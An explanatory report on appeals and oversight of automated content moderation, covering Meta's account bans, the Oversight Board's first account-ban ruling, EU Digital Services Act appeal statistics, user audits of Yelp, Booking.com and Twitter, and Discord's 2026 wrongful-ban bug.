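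Users' accounts of the appeals process seem inconsistent with careful human review. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another. Meta had cited its rules on fraud and deception but never said which post broke them, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Ault's appeal was over in minutes. A researcher's submission to the Oversight Board (2026) describes users whose appeal button did nothing or opened a blank page. People Over Platforms Worldwide's campaign *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support* demands human-led appeals, and its petition has more than 61,000 signatures.

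The signatures don't show how many bans were wrong, and a quick rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved. But users can't see who or what reviewed their appeals, so they also need a folk model of the appeal process. Someone who believes that only software reads appeals may fill an appeal with keywords or decide not to write one.

Meta defends its accuracy with figures that are easy to misread. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed less than 0.1 percent of all content by mistake, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second is more relevant to someone whose post was removed. Neither gives the error rate for account bans. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

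According to Constantin, a Meta spokesman told the New York Times in July 2026 that the company's new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. The spokesman also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those cases are not evidence against the new ones. But even if his figures also hold for account bans, the new tools would make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human staff make, and the users wrongly banned would still need an appeal that works.

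### What the Oversight Board criticized

The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on an account ban for the first time on 4 June 2026. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed that Meta was right to disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But the Board also criticized how Meta bans people in general.

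Meta can disable an account immediately for a sufficiently dangerous post, or after strikes for lesser violations add up. The Board found this distinction hard to follow even after reading several of Meta's policy pages, some of which contradicted each other. One page said that a 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes and another said ten, so a user with seven strikes could not tell from them whether she could face that restriction.

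Meta also had not published all of Instagram's penalties short of a ban. It told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live. Accounts need more than 1,000 followers to broadcast live, so a small account could go from warnings and removed posts to a permanent ban with no penalty in between that affected its owner.

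More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. The Board didn't investigate these complaints, and people with a grievance were the most likely to write in. Still, it responded with principles for all platforms, including that users should be able to submit written reasons for an appeal and still see the reasons for a ban after losing the account. The Board added that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process.

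The Board says a notice should specify the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal. Such a notice is closer to the second one in the table than to the third. The Board also wants users to have a history of their violations, which could supply what the notice leaves out if the history identifies the posts.

The case tested little of this. Meta chose it, the ban was justified, and the Board received no statement from the banned user. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. The Board also can't yet accept appeals from people who have lost their accounts, according to Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

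### How often appeals succeed

The best figures on how often appeals succeed come from the EU, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to let users complain and to report the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports that 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025 led to reversals. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN.

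These reversal rates can be higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the mistaken removals are appealed and a tenth of the correct ones are, there will be 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 50 of the 140, or 36 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were mistakes. Meta's estimate of one mistake in ten removals is therefore compatible with a reversal rate of a third. The other 50 mistakes would stand because nobody appealed them.

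A low rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, or it may be less willing to admit them.

Users in the EU who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

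In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 percent of those. A default ruling isn't binding, and the user still doesn't learn what the platform objected to.

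Default rulings also distort the overall figures. Maynard found that 85.5 percent of out-of-court decisions went against the platforms. Many of these were probably defaults, so the figure reflects missing evidence more than bad decisions. Some of the people with most at stake can't use the Centre because it doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, and Rodney's case involved both.

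People who repeatedly appeal on a wrong theory of why they were penalized can temporarily lose the ability to appeal. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube reported 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. Many of these people may have been wasting YouTube's time, but a user who keeps defending the wrong video could look much the same to the platform.

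### Whether a chance to appeal feels fair

A working appeal process does not necessarily make people feel better about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy, see the system as more accountable, or feel more in control.

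One reason may be that participants used their written appeals to raise complaints that a form for disputing a single removal can't settle. Besides contesting the decision, they objected to the use of automation, to the system's inconsistency and even to the goal of moderating content.

A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a scenario in which an algorithm decided on loans. Explanations made people think they had been better informed, and being able to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight improved either impression. People may find a bank's appeals process more credible than Facebook's.

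Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected mistakes. An operator that judged its appeals process by users' satisfaction could wrongly drop or keep it, because satisfaction doesn't measure how many wrongful bans the process corrects.

### What European law makes operators say

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the user broke, why the content broke it, any use of automation, and how to appeal. It must be as specific as reasonably possible and allow the user to pursue the available remedies effectively. "You violated our terms" doesn't meet this standard, and a notice that names the rule but not the post often won't either.

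The DSA also bars platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means. In January 2026 the Commission was asked how it enforces this rule (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). Users can't easily enforce it themselves because they can't see whether a person handled their complaint.

In 2024, the Amsterdam court that ruled for Danny Mekić applied these duties to a shadowban. Under the ruling, a platform must notify the user and give a reason specific to the case even when it only hides an account from search suggestions. The lower court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that a user who suspects a shadowban can sometimes get the real reason by suing.

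The GDPR covers automated decisions well beyond social media. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The company might instead explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

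This requires companies to describe the rule they applied, at least as it affected the individual. Someone who learns that she would have passed without an unpaid bill can check whether the bill is hers. The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest, reasoning that people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.

The Platform Work Directive adds rights for couriers, drivers and others who work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country missed the deadline, workers there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

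Legal duties haven't yet produced good notices everywhere. Notebookcheck reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025, most often about platforms that restricted accounts, content or services without properly explaining why. These laws also don't help Ault in Toronto.

### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

Operators object that detailed reasons show abusers what to change. This concern is real when one person runs a hundred accounts, because he could disguise each one differently and use the notices to learn what gave him away. But the bans alone would already show him which disguises failed. A reason helps him most when several things could have triggered the ban, which is also when an honest user needs it most.

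The law limits disclosure in some cases. The DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so platforms don't have to help spammers avoid detection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court said that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A dispute body could examine sensitive evidence in a similar way if platforms sent it.

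Account thieves pose a different problem, because they may pretend to be the owner. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. An operator has good reason to check who is asking before it discusses security signals or restores an account. The check also needs to work for people who are locked out.

The objection is strongest for thresholds and detection signals, because the Kenyan experiment suggests that people can exploit them when they are easy to fake. It is much weaker for the post or act that led to the penalty. If Hanson had been running a fraud, she would have had a good idea which posts Meta meant, but if she was innocent, she had no way to know what to defend.

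## What folk models reveal to those who oversee a system, and what they hide

A successful appeal restores one account, but the fault that caused the ban may still get other people banned. Finding such faults is the job of oversight, which means checking and correcting a system as a whole. Operators, regulators, courts and outside researchers all do some of it. Besides any records they can get, they can use users' beliefs about the system, which are plentiful but unreliable evidence.

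### Users as auditors

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as users detecting, investigating and making sense of a system's harmful behavior during ordinary use. Typically someone notices a problem and tells others, people test possible explanations, and the operator may eventually fix it, though many audits stall before then.

Users are worth taking seriously because they see outcomes the operator never thought to check. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After launch, the team learned from users that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

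Users of the travel site Booking.com found a fault in its hotel ratings. Unhappy guests chose the lowest option for every question, expecting a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. They had no forum where they could discuss the problem, so they described it in their hotel reviews. A researcher who had also noticed the problem as a guest confirmed it with a formal audit. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves.

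The rating system is not an enforcer, and its fault was unusually easy to confirm because guests could see both their answers and the resulting score. It was harder for users who suspected in 2020 that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white faces. One posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell. It still showed him after the user swapped their positions, and again after the user swapped their ties to check whether a red tie explained the result. These checks are good experimental practice, but people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it, but after the users' tests the company promised to rely on the software less.

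### Yelp's hidden filter

The filter on the review site Yelp is closer to an automated enforcer. It moves reviews it flags as fake off a business's main page and leaves them out of the rating. But a logged-in reviewer still sees her own filtered review among the recommended ones.

In *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) analyzed 458 forum posts about Yelp's review filter by 242 users of the site. Some had logged out and discovered what the filter was doing, and they told others how to check. The researchers also interviewed 15 Yelp users, 12 of whom did not know that Yelp filtered reviews and so could hardly have complained about it.

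Forum users also had theories about how the filter worked. The most common was that the filter favored reviews from people who were active on Yelp, which fits Yelp's statement that it considers a reviewer's activity. One business owner with few customers reported that Yelp had filtered all three of the business's reviews, although real clients had written them. Even if the filter rarely makes mistakes, an overseer could learn from this report that those mistakes hurt some businesses more than others. Losing three reviews barely affects a busy restaurant, but a sculptor who takes a few commissions a year may have no others.

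Many business owners believed that Yelp hid positive reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The Federal Trade Commission received nearly 700 reports accusing Yelp of this, but courts dismissed the lawsuits. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research that found the ratings of filtered reviews did not differ significantly between advertisers and other businesses. That comparison doesn't quite test the owners' claim, which was often about what happened just after they turned down a sales call.

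Shen and colleagues point out that the unproven bias at Yelp got far more publicity than the proven fault at Booking.com. They suggest this may be because the Yelp owners' livelihoods were at stake. An overseer who investigated whatever caused the most outrage would have started with Yelp, where the evidence was weaker.

What overseers learn also depends on which users they ask. Among 150 Yelp users whose position Eslami and colleagues could classify, members of Yelp's "elite" program were much more likely to defend the filter (a correlation of 0.59), and business owners were somewhat more likely to criticize it. Other users said the filter rarely touched elite members' reviews. If so, a company that consults its most loyal users is asking the people least likely to have seen the filter make mistakes.

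### Why the number of complaints is a poor alarm

Suppose an enforcer imposes a million penalties a year and 1 percent of them are wrong. Of the people it wrongly penalizes, 20 percent complain, and 5 percent of those it rightly penalizes also complain, because some disagree with the rule and others hope the penalty will be reversed anyway. The first row of the table shows the result.

| Situation | Wrongful penalties | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | All complaints |
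| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of penalties are wrong | 10,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 51,500 |
| 2% are wrong | 20,000 | 4,000 | 49,000 | 53,000 |
| 2% are wrong, and half as many of the wrongly penalized complain | 20,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 51,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the complaints in the first row are justified, although wrongly penalized people are four times as likely to complain as rightly penalized people. If the error rate doubles, complaints rise by about 3 percent. The operator would see almost the same increase if the error rate stayed constant and the share of rightly penalized people who complain rose from 5 to 5.15 percent.

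Reviewing the complaints carefully would help in the second row, where the justified share rises to 7.5 percent, but not in the third. In the third row, people have come to expect that nobody will listen, perhaps after hearing about appeals that Meta rejected within minutes. Wrongful penalties have doubled, yet complaints have fallen slightly and the justified share is still about 4 percent. Few appeals may therefore mean that the system is accurate or that people have given up on appealing.

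Operators therefore have to review a random sample of penalties, whether or not anyone complained. In a sample of 2,000, they would expect to find about 20 mistakes at the original error rate and 40 at the doubled one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The sample should include penalties that users don't know about. Mixing in some posts that the system left alone would also help keep reviewers from assuming the system was right.

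Random samples are bad at finding rare faults, though. If a fault causes 200 of the million penalties, a sample of 2,000 has about a 67 percent chance of including none of them. But if 200 people all report losing their accounts over the same kind of harmless picture, the pattern would be hard to overlook, as long as somebody reads the complaints and doesn't just count them.

### Faults that disappear when people adapt

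When people avoid an act that a system wrongly penalizes, there are fewer mistakes to count. Suppose a filter wrongly removes one in ten photos of surgical scars, and 1,000 people each post one such photo a month. The filter makes 100 mistakes a month. If 900 of those people hear about the removals and stop posting these photos, it makes only 10. Recorded mistakes fall by 90 percent, although the filter is as likely as before to remove a scar photo.

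Sampling penalties wouldn't reveal this, because there are fewer wrongful penalties to find. The operator would have to run the filter on a stored set of permitted scar photos and count how many it removes. It could find out that scar photos need testing by asking people what they have stopped posting. Even a wrong folk model can help the operator identify what people no longer post, and therefore where the penalty records are least informative.

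Users who adapt to Yelp's filter could also hide its faults. When Eslami and colleagues showed interviewees which reviews Yelp had filtered, six said they would write differently in future, for example by adding detail or pictures. Seven said they would use Yelp less or stop. These were only intentions, but if people acted on them, the filter would hide fewer genuine reviews without getting better at recognizing them.

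### Discord's wrongful bans

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that a bug had wrongly banned thousands of people since May. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the number at about 8,200, including some 200 banned over the previous weekend for posting images with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. The figures from Discord's support account add up to about 8,400. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that at least one user said Discord had accused them of posting child sexual abuse material.

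GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation. Discord uses software to compare images with known harmful material, and expects some false matches. When the software finds a match, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee has checked the image. Instead, the bug banned the account and kept the ban in place even after employees had cleared the user.

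Users' reports probably led to the disclosure. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* traces the controversy to a user who posted that Discord's AI was banning people for any square grid. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) quotes The Verge as saying that Discord's statement followed a week of such reports. Dellinger writes that the problem got the company's attention only after the 200 weekend bans. But Discord didn't say in its explanation how its staff found the bug, so an internal check may also have contributed.

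The users' folk model was partly right, since grid images did lead to bans that weekend. But if every grid had triggered a ban, a platform with more than 200 million monthly users would presumably have banned far more than 200 people. The model also didn't explain why the bans lasted, or account for the roughly 8,000 earlier bans, which involved other harmless images. The people banned earlier had no striking pattern to compare, and some may have been reluctant to discuss a ban that linked them to child abuse. Their bans stayed out of the news for up to two months.

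Discord could have found this fault without its users' help. Its employees had cleared people who remained banned, so a daily list of accounts that were both cleared and banned would have exposed the bug in May. The company conceded that it "should have caught this sooner". It also said it had lifted all the bans, but Windows Central notes that X users disputed this in a correction attached to Discord's post.

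### What outside supervisors can see

Outsiders can't run a check like that on Discord's records. In the EU, the DSA gives them a partial view of online platforms, but not of hiring software or tax audits. The European Commission supervises platforms that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month, and national authorities supervise the rest. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the platforms it supervises in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

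Since September 2023, platforms have had to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. Every published statement names the platform and indicates whether the decision was automated, but the database must exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains. Outsiders can therefore count decisions but usually can't see a removed post to judge whether the platform was right.

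Even the counts in the database are doubtful. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research showing that Facebook and Instagram reported no fully automated moderation there, although their own transparency reports described extensive use of it.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analyzed 1.58 billion statements that eight social media platforms submitted to a database between March and October 2024. They found no significant change in moderation around that June's European elections. The platforms may have done nothing special, or the database may be too crude to show what they did. The database therefore could not settle a complaint that a platform had clamped down on political posts before the vote. They also found that early concerns about the database's consistency and completeness persisted a year after its launch.

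Platforms may not be entirely to blame for the many reports filed under a catch-all category, since they often have to choose between categories that overlap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the database's categories with platforms' own terms and suggests that the categories' poor design is partly responsible. The evidence is tentative, because the software's matches between terms and categories agreed only modestly with a human annotator's.

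Supervisors can still catch some errors by comparing a platform's reports. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes this for Instagram, using its individual statements, transparency reports and risk assessments. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but reports that agree could all contain the same mistake.

Researchers can also ask the largest platforms for data. They have had the right to request public data since 2023, but a procedure for requesting non-public data came only in July 2025, and an application portal opened that October. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations showing that platforms delay or refuse requests for public data. It warns that researchers who want internal data may have to specify exactly what they need without knowing what the platform holds.

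The data that platforms give researchers has large gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, set up one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok, recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, and looked for them in the platforms' official research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to 83 percent of the accompanying data. The accounts mostly followed political content, so the gaps may differ for other content, and both companies have since changed what they provide. Meta's tool also replaces Instagram's post identifiers, so Bekavac and Mayer may have failed to match some posts that were there.

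Gaps like these matter for claims about hidden penalties, because a study could miss demotion if its research tool tends to omit demoted posts.

The Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, and has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also fall short. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and data access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The largest platforms also publish yearly risk assessments and reports from outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

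### Turning a belief into a test

An overseer with access to a company's records could test a widespread belief like the Yelp owners' suspicion. "Yelp punishes businesses that won't advertise" is too vague to test, but the overseer could check whether, in the month after a business turns down a sales call, the filter hides a larger share of its positive reviews than it otherwise would have. This version specifies the trigger, the penalty and the period, and the overseer can test it before considering Yelp's motive.

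The overseer should then ask what else could cause the same complaints. Owners may look at their reviews more closely after a sales call. Salespeople may also prefer to call businesses that are suddenly getting many reviews, including many from new reviewers, whose reviews the filter is more likely to hide.

Comparing the businesses that refused with similar ones that salespeople plan to call but haven't yet would help rule these out, much as the slowly moderated comments did on ChangeMyView. If the share of positive reviews that the filter hides rises nearly as much over the same two months at the businesses not yet called, refusing explains little of the increase. The overseer should also check businesses that agreed to advertise, because if their share rises just as much, refusing isn't the cause.

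Before looking at the results, the overseer should decide how large a difference would matter and how many businesses the test needs. It should choose the businesses at random from Yelp's call records, not from complaints, since the businesses that complained are the ones whose reviews disappeared. Each business should count once, however many reviews it has, to avoid the error that made TikTok's political gaps look overwhelming.

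Yelp holds the call records and the filter's history, so a regulator or court might have to order the company to hand them over. Outside researchers could record which reviews are visible each day, but they would have to ask business owners about the calls, and owners with a grievance would be the most likely to answer.

If businesses that refused lose more reviews, investigators can look for the reason in the filter's code and the company's messages, and only then consider intent. If those businesses don't lose more, the overseer should publish the method, the figures and the largest difference the test could have missed. Owners could then check the results against their own reviews. Because Yelp keeps changing its filter, someone would need to repeat the test from time to time.
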